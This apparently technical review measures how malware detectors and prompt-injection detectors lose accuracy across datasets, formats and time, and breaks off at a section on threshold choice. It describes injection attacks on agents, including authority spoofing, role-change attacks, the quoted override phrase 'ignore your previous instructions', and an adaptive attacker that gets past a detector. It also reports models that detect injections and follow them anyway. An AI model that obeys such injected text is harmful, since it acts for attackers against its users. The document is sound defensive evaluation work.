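### How detectors age

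The test on users' machines covered programs first seen within a few months of the training period, which left little time for the detector to become outdated. Malware authors keep changing their programs, and a detector's FNR tends to rise as the malware it encounters becomes less like its training data, a problem researchers call concept drift.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, measured it on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They argue that many published tests hide the effect, and they require a fair test to follow three rules:

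1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each part of the test come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the wild.

The first rule excludes the common practice of splitting a collection at random. A random split usually puts some members of each malware family in the training set, so the detector is rarely tested on new families, which keep appearing in real use.

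The second rule prevents a detector from scoring well without learning anything about malware. For example, if all the malware in a collection is from 2014 and all the benign apps are from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for Android functions introduced in 2015.

The third rule affects false alarms more than misses. Many malware papers report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

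F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10% of the test apps are malware, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of about 82% and an F1 of 0.81. If 90% are malware, its precision rises to 99.7% and its F1 to 0.89, but it still misses 20% of the malware. Kan and colleagues used 10% malware in their tests, after finding estimates of the malware share among Android apps that ranged from about 6% to 16%.

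The tests covered Drebin, a well-known static detector, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Drebin's F1 was 0.98 with random splits and 90% malware in both the training and test sets. It fell to 0.85 with random splits and 10% malware, and to 0.47 when all three rules were applied.

To summarise performance over time, Kan and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). If P(k) is the detector's result in month k on some measure, such as F1 or recall, and N is the number of months, then

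AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2

The area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line that joins the monthly results. If recall is 0.9 in the first month, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third, the AUT is (0.75 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.60. A detector with a recall of 0.6 in every month has the same AUT, but calculating the AUT for shorter periods too can show the difference.

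Kan and colleagues trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and did not update them. The AUT for F1 in each three-month period was as follows, with Drebin's result first and DeepDrebin's second:

| Test year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| 2016 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
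| 2017 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.13 |

Both detectors performed fairly well for nine months, then declined until early 2017. They partly recovered before collapsing at the end of 2018, which suggests that their age wasn't the only factor. The malware circulating at the time probably mattered too.

F1 combines misses with false alarms, but Kan and colleagues also give the AUT for recall. Drebin's recall AUT was 0.49 over the first two years, an average monthly FNR of 51%, and 0.39 over all four years, an average of 61%. Over the four years it missed 13,251 malicious apps, about two thirds of the roughly 20,000 in the test. Its FPR was just under 2%.

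Training Drebin on a larger share of malware reduced its misses but caused more false alarms. When malware made up 55% of the training set instead of 10%, misses fell to 10,409 and false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

The rules can also change which detector looks best. The original conference paper, *TESSERACT* (2018), included a third Android detector, MaMaDroid, which had the best published F1 of the three, measured on data with 86% malware. Under the three rules, its AUT for F1 over two years was 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for the neural network.

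### Retraining and its cost

Regular retraining recovers much of the loss. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps seen so far, its four-year AUT for F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.79. This required labels for 201,490 apps, or about 138 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 a day by hand.

Labelling a few well-chosen apps takes much less work. Labelling only the 1% of apps that Drebin was least certain about each month raised the AUT to 0.63 with 1,993 labels. But this method seldom selects malware that Drebin confidently classifies as harmless, so a new family of that kind could stay out of the training set for a long time.

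Detectors seem to age more slowly outside Android. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows programs from 2017, and its AUT for F1 was 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its recall fell noticeably at the start of 2018, but the dataset's makers had deliberately included harder malware for that year, so part of the fall comes from their selection. A detector for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks.

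### Malware that every antivirus engine missed at first

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent data from 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Most are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The researchers trained a static detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. It missed 5.5% of the malware at an FPR of 1%.

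The dataset also includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged these files when they first appeared, but at least five flagged each one when VirusTotal rescanned it 30 or more days later. Like the malware in the users' machines study, these files had already got past working defences.

Joyce and colleagues give no detection rate for the challenge set, so there is no FNR to compare with the 5.5%. They instead report AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

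The detector's AUROC fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.954 on the challenge set. The size of that drop doesn't show how much more malware the detector missed, because an AUROC of 0.954 alone is compatible with any detection rate from 0 to about 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The PR AUC fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall is due to the smaller share of malicious files in the challenge test, not to missed malware. Half of the files in the ordinary test set are malicious, compared with only 2% in the challenge test, because Joyce and colleagues combined the challenge files with 303,000 benign ones. At a TPR of 94.5% and an FPR of 1%, that difference alone lowers precision from 99% to 66%.

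Another of their tests shows that the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Joyce and colleagues combined the same benign files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set. Malware was even rarer in that test, at 0.9%, but the PR AUC was 0.899. The challenge files are therefore harder for this detector than malware from new families. Its FNR on them is probably well above 5.5%, but these scores aren't enough to calculate it.

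Results also varied by file type. Detectors trained on a single type had a PR AUC of 0.85 on the challenge files for .NET programs, a kind of Windows software, and 0.24 on those for Android apps. The Android figure is weak evidence for any claim about Android, because it comes from only 256 malicious files and the general detector scored 0.76 on the same files.

The challenge set doesn't show how common such malware is in the wild, because Joyce and colleagues took a fixed number of ordinary malicious files each week but tried to make the challenge set as large as possible.

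Twelve large families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and ordinary test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer each. A detector could miss every file from those small families and its overall FNR would hardly change.

### Recent work on Android

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that represent an app as a map of which functions call which. The best detectors classified more than 94% of apps correctly on a standard benchmark. On new variants of known malware families, performance fell by up to 45%.

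That figure isn't an FNR, because detectors in the benchmark sort apps into five classes, one benign and four malicious. Labelling adware as a trojan counts as an error, even though a real product would block the app either way. The benchmark also removes the functions' names and code. Tran and colleagues found that restoring this information made the detectors more robust to unfamiliar malware, so its absence may explain part of the fall.

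Two other datasets now allow much longer studies of ageing. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37% of them are malware, far more than the 10% that Kan and colleagues consider realistic, so precision and F1 measured on the full set would be too high. *McNdroid* (2026) covers the same years with three kinds of data on each app: its static features, its behaviour in a sandbox and its map of function calls. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues found that agreement between the three declines over time. A product that combines several detectors may therefore get more conflicting results as it ages, although disagreement can also be a useful sign that a detector needs retraining.

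None of these Android studies tests detectors on traces from users' phones. They add evidence that unfamiliar malware is harder to detect, but they don't show whether the gap between sandboxes and real machines is as large on Android as it was on Windows.

### Labels made from antivirus votes

To calculate an FNR, researchers need to know which files are malicious. Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so they usually count how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag each one. The rules vary:

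| Study | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Android | 4 or more engines | 0 engines | 1 to 3 engines |
| Joyce and colleagues | 5 or more unrelated engines | 0 engines | 1 to 4 engines |
| Kaya and colleagues | More than 5 engines | 5 engines or fewer | None |

Leaving out the uncertain files makes the labels more reliable, but it also tends to remove the malware that is hardest to detect. Suppose a collection has 1,000 malicious files. At least five engines flag 800 of them, and the detector under test misses 5% of those. Between one and four engines flag another 150, and the detector misses half. No engine flags the last 50, and the detector misses 90%. It misses 40 + 75 + 45 = 160 files in total, an FNR of 16%. If the test counts a file as malware only when at least five engines flag it, it includes only the first 800 files and measures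 an FNR of 5%.

The 50 files that no engine flags also distort the FPR, because the rule labels them benign. If the detector correctly flags five of them, those five count as false alarms. In a test with a fixed FPR, this can raise the threshold and lower the detector's measured detection rate on the remaining malware.

Some earlier studies had removed every program that between 1 and 19 engines flagged, so Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out these uncertain files. They made up 27.7% of the test set from users' machines and 15.9% of the sandbox test set. Without them, the FNR of the detector trained on users' machines fell from 50.5% to 33.1%. The FNR of the sandbox-trained detector fell from 83.3% to 77.4% on users' machines and from 6.8% to 3.3% in the sandbox.

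The lower figures still have some merit, because some of the programs removed may be harmless, as the Roblox case shows. A detector that passes a harmless program mislabeled as malware hasn't missed an attack, so the true FNR could be below 50.5%. It could also be higher, because Kaya and colleagues label programs with one to five votes as benign, and some of those may be malware.

Votes also change with time, as antivirus companies discover new malware and update their engines. All 6,315 files in the EMBER2024 challenge set had zero votes on the day they first appeared. A researcher who labelled them that day would have called them benign and marked a detector correct for missing them. Joyce and colleagues avoided this by ensuring that every apparently benign file had a second scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.

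Even 30 days may be too short, because VirusTotal labels take about a year to settle, according to a study by Zhu and colleagues (2020) that Kaya and colleagues cite. For their test set, Kaya and colleagues used votes collected in 2022, four years after the programs ran. For training, they used votes from before April 2018 where they could find them, because a company training a detector at that time would not have had later votes.

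Kaya and colleagues compared old and new labels for the training programs and found that 98% of the labels matched in the sandbox data and 97% in the data from users' machines. They concluded that the changes had little effect. But only about 3% of the training programs from users' machines were malicious, so the 3% whose labels changed could include a large share of the malware.

The delay also makes retraining harder than it appears in the Android experiments. Kan and colleagues use a single vote count for each app, so their monthly retraining doesn't include the wait for engines to recognise new malware. In practice, a detector retrained after a month may learn to classify some of the newest malware as benign.

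Malware that no engine ever flags stays labelled as benign no matter how long the wait, both in these datasets and in any collection of agent skills labelled by antivirus verdicts. Finding it requires people to review a sample of the files that the engines passed.

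## Do prompt-injection detectors' test scores carry over to the text that agents read?

Prompt-injection detectors can also catch far fewer attacks when the text changes. Liu ran fifteen of them on three benchmarks. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, had an FNR of 4.9% on that benchmark and 97.9% on the attacks in AgentDojo's tool outputs.

A team choosing a detector might well have seen only the first kind of result. Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai tested nine open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

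### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Much of what an agent reads is serialized data, such as calendar records, transaction lists and short confirmations. AgentDojo and τ-bench come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu collected this kind of text by running those calls without an LLM and recording what the tools returned. Nobody had planted injections in the data, so he could reliably label every output benign. He collected 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

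For the attacks, he put an injection in every place that AgentDojo provides for one, repeated the same calls, and labelled any output that differed from its clean version as injected. He had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines when it formats a record, so the search labelled every output with one of the attack templates as benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

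The main AgentDojo test has 432 injected and 585 benign outputs. For τ-bench, Liu produced 584 injected outputs by adding InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. For BIPIA, he used only attacks from the half that its creators reserve for testing.

Liu set a separate threshold for each detector on each benchmark, using the same benign items on which he measured the FPR. This favours the detectors, because a real operator must choose a threshold in advance. It also makes some results unstable. One percent of 585 outputs is about six, so a few odd records can move the threshold a long way. For example, the judge built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

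### Detection rates on three benchmarks

The first two columns of figures give the FPR on clean tool outputs at the default threshold. The other three give the TPR at an FPR of 1%. All figures are percentages.

| Detector (year) | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAI v1 (2023) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
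| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| ProtectAI v2-small (2024) | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| TestSavant-L (2024) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
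| Qualifire Sentinel (2025) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Sentinel v2 (2025) | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

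Horizon-Labs, a small detector from 2026, did best on both agent benchmarks. It missed 17.8% of the AgentDojo attacks and none on τ-bench, with almost no false alarms at its default threshold, but it missed 62.3% on BIPIA. Prismor missed fewer attacks than Sheltron on AgentDojo (28% versus 80%) but more on τ-bench (85% versus 5%).

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench.

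None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to pass the usual test, so the last two could reflect a real but weak relationship. Even so, a correlation of 0.28 means that when two detectors were compared, the one that did better on one agent benchmark also did better on the other only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

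PIGuard's drop on AgentDojo also depends on the threshold. At its default of 0.5, it caught 73.1% of the attacks but flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of the benign outputs, detection fell to 2.1%, because some of them scored as high as nearly all of the attacks. On BIPIA, the default threshold caught 92.6% of attacks and flagged 0.2% of benign items, so an operator who tested PIGuard there would not see the high false-positive rate on AgentDojo or the loss of detection at a stricter threshold.

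### False alarms on tool outputs

The detectors' ranking by false positive rate was more consistent. The rank correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors had the same order on both. The rates themselves could still differ a lot. Prismor flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while the first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench.

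A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text was a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. The first version of Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of passages from software documentation, emails and web pages, but under 1% of tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 3.8% of the passages but a far larger share of the tool outputs.

Liu also counted how many tasks would fail if the system stopped whenever a detector flagged a clean output. ProtectAI v2 would stop 69% of AgentDojo tasks and PIGuard 60%, although each flagged only about 30% of the outputs. Wolf Defender would stop 3% and Horizon-Labs none.

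Some false positives result from how the text is formatted or labeled. AgentDojo formats its records as YAML, which puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about 74% of the attacks. Sheltron accepts a label for the text's source. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on clean τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%.

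Neither change solved the problem of missed attacks. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at an FPR of 1%. Sheltron caught fewer attacks with the more specific label (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%).

### What the training data explains

Liu argues that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. He searched PIGuard's published training data for BIPIA's text and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails. None of the test-half attacks appears there, but both halves come from the same source and their attacks are placed in the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers, so PIGuard's BIPIA score shows how it performs on familiar material. Including the training-half attacks in the test raised its detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

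PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, each in a short prompt with a generic task sentence. Liu's τ-bench test places the instructions inside product records instead. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine, so training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage. However, nine instructions are too few to rule out a benefit of several points.

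Liu searched five public datasets that were used to train Horizon-Labs and contain injections in documents or tool responses. He found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent, so Horizon-Labs's good results on the agent benchmarks don't seem to come from memorising the attacks. However, his searches find only exact copies and would miss paraphrases.

The style of the attack probably matters as well as the form of the training inputs. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, yet it missed 80% of AgentDojo's attacks. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 missed only 31% and 39%, although neither had agent training data, according to Meta's documentation. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", which is what Prompt Guard 2 looks for. Liu gives the same explanation for why Prismor, which was trained on ordinary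 prompts, did well on AgentDojo but badly on τ-bench, where the attacks are plain requests.

Neither judge was trained specifically to detect prompt injections. Llama-3.1-8B's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorised the benchmark. Both judges caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark, but fewer than 15% on BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks they missed include harmless requests unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of those, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

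Giving a small detector the user's request does not necessarily help. Sheltron has an input field that can hold the request, though its developers don't document this use. When Liu put the request there, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at an FPR of 1% fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Liu could examine the training data of only two detectors. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this limit by training his own detectors. He combined 18 datasets that together contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, and attempts to extract hidden prompts, as well as benign text.

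His detectors are linear probes. A probe computes a score as a weighted sum of an LLM's activations, the numbers that the model produces internally as it processes a text. Probes need access to these activations, so they aren't direct substitutes for detectors such as PIGuard.

Fomin tested the same kind of probe in two ways. In cross-validation, he split the pooled texts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so texts from each dataset appeared in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the first test and 0.912 in the second, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four LLMs, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

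As with the malware challenge set, the drop in AUROC doesn't show how many more attacks a detector would miss. At an FPR of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.996 has an FNR of at most 40%, while one with an AUROC of 0.912 could have any FNR from about 8% to 100%.

Six datasets have official test sets, which allowed Fomin to compare accuracy dataset by dataset. Holding out the whole dataset from training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on one and 25.4 on another. He argues that the overall gap understates the problem because it includes benign datasets that are easy in both tests. But the gap might also overstate the problem, because the overall AUROC for held-out datasets pools scores from many separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. The accuracy gaps for individual datasets don't involve this pooling, and some are still large.

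The probes seem to have learned partly to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label. A probe can use email formatting to classify all the Enron emails as benign without learning anything about injections. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset that a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

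To find such shortcuts, he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active for any one text. He then measured how far each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If *w* is the weight of a feature in a probe trained on everything, and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset *i*, then

retention = the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ / *w* over all datasets *i*

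Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. If the weight stays between 1.8 and 2.1 whichever dataset is removed, the feature's retention is 0.9. If removing one dataset cuts the weight to 0.2, the feature's retention is 0.1, and it is probably a shortcut. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the LLM. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training texts more weight and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

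He also tested existing products. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reports that Prompt Guard 2, Meta's LlamaGuard and an LLM judge detected 7% to 37% of indirect attacks on agents. The later version drops that range from its abstract. It compares the detectors at matched false positive rates and finds that the probes did better than all three on indirect attacks and attacks on agents.

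Fomin notes that Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard accept only text, so they can't use the tool definitions that some attacks on agents involve. Liu gave Prompt Guard 2 each tool output as plain text, and it caught 58% to 69% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks. The two papers describe Prompt Guard 2 quite differently, probably in part because they use different attacks.

### Long documents

Agents also read papers, contracts and email threads that are many times longer than a tool output. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on four tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising email threads and reviewing code. They used GPT-5 to generate 100 long documents for each task. The detector tests used "authority spoofing", an attack in which the injected text claims to come from somebody in charge. In a paper, for instance, a fake message from the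 conference committee asks for a high rating.

Most detectors were close to useless on these documents, with either many false alarms or many misses. A DeBERTa detector from Protect AI flagged nothing, so its FNR was 100% on every task. A DistilBERT detector flagged every document, clean or not. PIShield did better, with no false alarms and an FNR of 13% on code, 34% on papers, 45% on résumés and 85% on emails. Results on real documents, including rejected conference papers and Enron emails, showed the same pattern.

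The results for Prompt Guard conflict with those from AgentDojo and τ-bench:

| Detector | Tool outputs, FPR | Long documents, FPR | Long documents, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5–32% | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0–0.6% | 41–95% | 0–5% |

Prompt Guard 2's low FNR on long documents is weak evidence that it can detect injections, because it also flagged most of the clean ones. The cause of the difference has not been established, but length is an obvious candidate. Prompt Guard has to process a long document in 512-token segments, and one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole document. A 10,000-token paper has about 20 segments, any of which could cause a false positive.

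But length alone can't explain the gap. In Liu's tests, Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.3% of short passages of ordinary text. At that rate, a document with 20 segments would have about a 6% chance of a false alarm, if the segments are independent. In LongPIBench, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of clean papers, which would require it to flag about 7% of segments, more than 20 times the rate in Liu's tests. The first Prompt Guard also had fewer false alarms on long documents than on tool outputs, the opposite of what we would expect if length caused the gap.

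The remaining explanations include the style of the generated documents and differences in how the two groups ran the model. Liu and colleagues also tested splitting documents into segments and found that it did not remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Neither FPR is a safe estimate for Prompt Guard 2 on an agent's own documents until somebody runs both sets of text through the same code.

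### Injections from real web pages

In the tests so far, researchers wrote the attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from the AI search company Perplexity, collected most of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each an attacked page and a clean copy, and 32,187 of the attacks come from live websites. The researchers kept the wording of each injection but rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

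The benchmark's attacks are probably easier to detect than those in the wild because of how they were collected. A page became a candidate only if an LLM-based classifier flagged it or its text matched one of 25 search patterns, which produced 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, the researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each check every page twice, and kept the pages that were judged to contain an injection in at least four of the six checks. Only 5.3% of the pages passed. The benchmark therefore excludes attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed, as well as those that the three models recognised fewer than four times. GPT-5.5, which helped select the pages, was also one of the detectors later tested on them.

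Chen and colleagues tested sixteen general models with a detection prompt. They also trained two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots, on pages from the same collection. They gave each model every page in three text forms: its HTML code, a simplified Markdown version, and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. The researchers checked that each form contained the full injection.

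They report accuracy and FPR rather than FNR, but half of the pages contain attacks, so FNR = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − FPR. Opus 5.5 didn't give a verdict on every page, so its FNRs below also take its F1 into account. Each cell gives the FPR, then the FNR, in percent.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, main threshold | 1 / 2 | 7 / 6 | 6 / 8 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 1 / 3 | 1 / 16 | 1 / 17 |
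| GPT-6 Astra | 14 / 3 | 15 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 / 2 | 21 / 3 | 19 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | 4 / 23 | 5 / 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 89 | 6 / 84 | 5 / 86 |

With an FPR of about 1%, BrowseSafe-Guard missed roughly 3% of the attacks in HTML and five or six times as many in the other two forms, even though the pages and injections were the same. An operator who measured the detector on HTML and then used it on Markdown would badly underestimate the FNR. Like PIGuard on BIPIA, BrowseSafe-Guard was also tested on familiar data, because its training pages came from the same collection. Its FNR on another company's traffic could be much higher.

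The largest general models missed few attacks but flagged about one in five to seven clean pages. Llama 3.1 8B missed almost 90% of the attacks in HTML, but it missed 22% of those on τ-bench when it was one of Liu's judges. Liu's prompt included the user's request, while the web test's prompt left it out and told the model to prefer "safe" unless the malicious intent was clear. A judge's FNR therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the text together.

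The effect of page format also varied with the attack. On Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that try to change the agent's role or preferences or that refer to its tools, but by only 4 points for attacks with an explicit "ignore previous instructions". This fits the earlier finding that models followed injections most often on plain text.

Checking a page in more than one form can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks using the single form that worked best, and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three forms counted as a detection. But that rule also gives a clean page three chances to trigger a false alarm.

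Some models miss more attacks when agents work from screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano missed about 10% of attacks in the accessibility tree and 75% in screenshots. Its FPR also fell from 39% to 7%, so it was less likely to flag any content, malicious or benign. BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot version, which was trained on such images, missed about 7% of attacks at an FPR of 6%.

Chen and colleagues did not test PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 or any of the other small detectors in Liu's table. The rates for those detectors still come from simulated tool outputs and assembled documents, and Liu warns that real tool outputs are messier.

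### Models that detect an injection and follow it anyway

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same attacked pages twice, once with the detection prompt and once as part of a task for a user. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those, or 74%, the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages and Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. "Following" included partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for, and attempted tool calls that did nothing. A separate test counted only injections that achieved the attacker's goal. The original injections did so on 2.1% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

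These results are a reason to run detection as a separate step. Having the same model classify each page first, and blocking the pages it flagged, would have stopped about three quarters of the cases in which a model followed an injection. It would also have blocked many clean pages, since Sonnet 5 flags 21% to 28% of them.

A separate detector gives much less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. They then let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent. The attacker succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. Almost all the successful attacks were on pages the detector had let through. The detector's FNR of 5.5% on fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide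 to how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

### Do prompt filters age?

Malware detectors miss more as malware changes, and prompt-injection detectors probably miss more as attacks change. Researchers have measured this directly for Android malware by freezing a detector and testing it on malware from each later month. The BrowseSafe++ attacks are dated, so they could be used for the same kind of test, but Chen and colleagues report detection rates only for the whole period.

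The mix of attacks changes over time. Among 30,552 distinct injections found on live pages, the share that tried to change the agent's role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while the share that worked in several stages fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. If a detector missed role attacks 30 percentage points more often than other attacks, the rise in their share would add about 4 points to its false negative rate within a year, even if no new kind of attack appeared.

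Chen and colleagues also saw new kinds of attack, where a kind is a combination of technique, place on the page and goal. Their count rose from 481 kinds at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. They conclude that attacks keep diversifying, but the pace seems to have slowed. The number of new kinds per 100 distinct injections fell from about 2 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1 in the first half of 2026 and 0.5 in the third quarter. These counts depend on the company's own classifier and search patterns, which would tend to miss the most unfamiliar attacks.

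Liu's results suggest, more weakly, that detectors catch a smaller share of attacks as they age. None of the six detectors from 2023 and 2024 caught more than 31% of attacks on either agent benchmark, while most of those from 2025 and 2026 caught over 60% on at least one. But ageing may not explain the gap, because the older detectors may have been no better at this task when they were new. Developers of the newer ones could also have studied AgentDojo, which came out in 2024, and Wolf Defender's developers report testing it on attacks from that benchmark.

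## Why can a default threshold let known attacks through?

A detector's default threshold is the same for every customer, but the best threshold depends on how harmful errors are, how common attacks are and the kind of text. A poorly chosen threshold can do harm even when the attacks are public. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors at a threshold of 0.5 on 47,611 examples from existing benchmarks. The detectors were the two versions of Prompt Guard 2; Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities; and a judge built on GPT-5.5.

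| Detector | FNR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 0.757 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.714 |
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 0.871 |
| Judge, GPT-5.5 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 0.897 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the benign items than of the attacks. About 86% of the attacks come from BIPIA, so these figures mostly describe BIPIA.

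### The threshold that minimises cost

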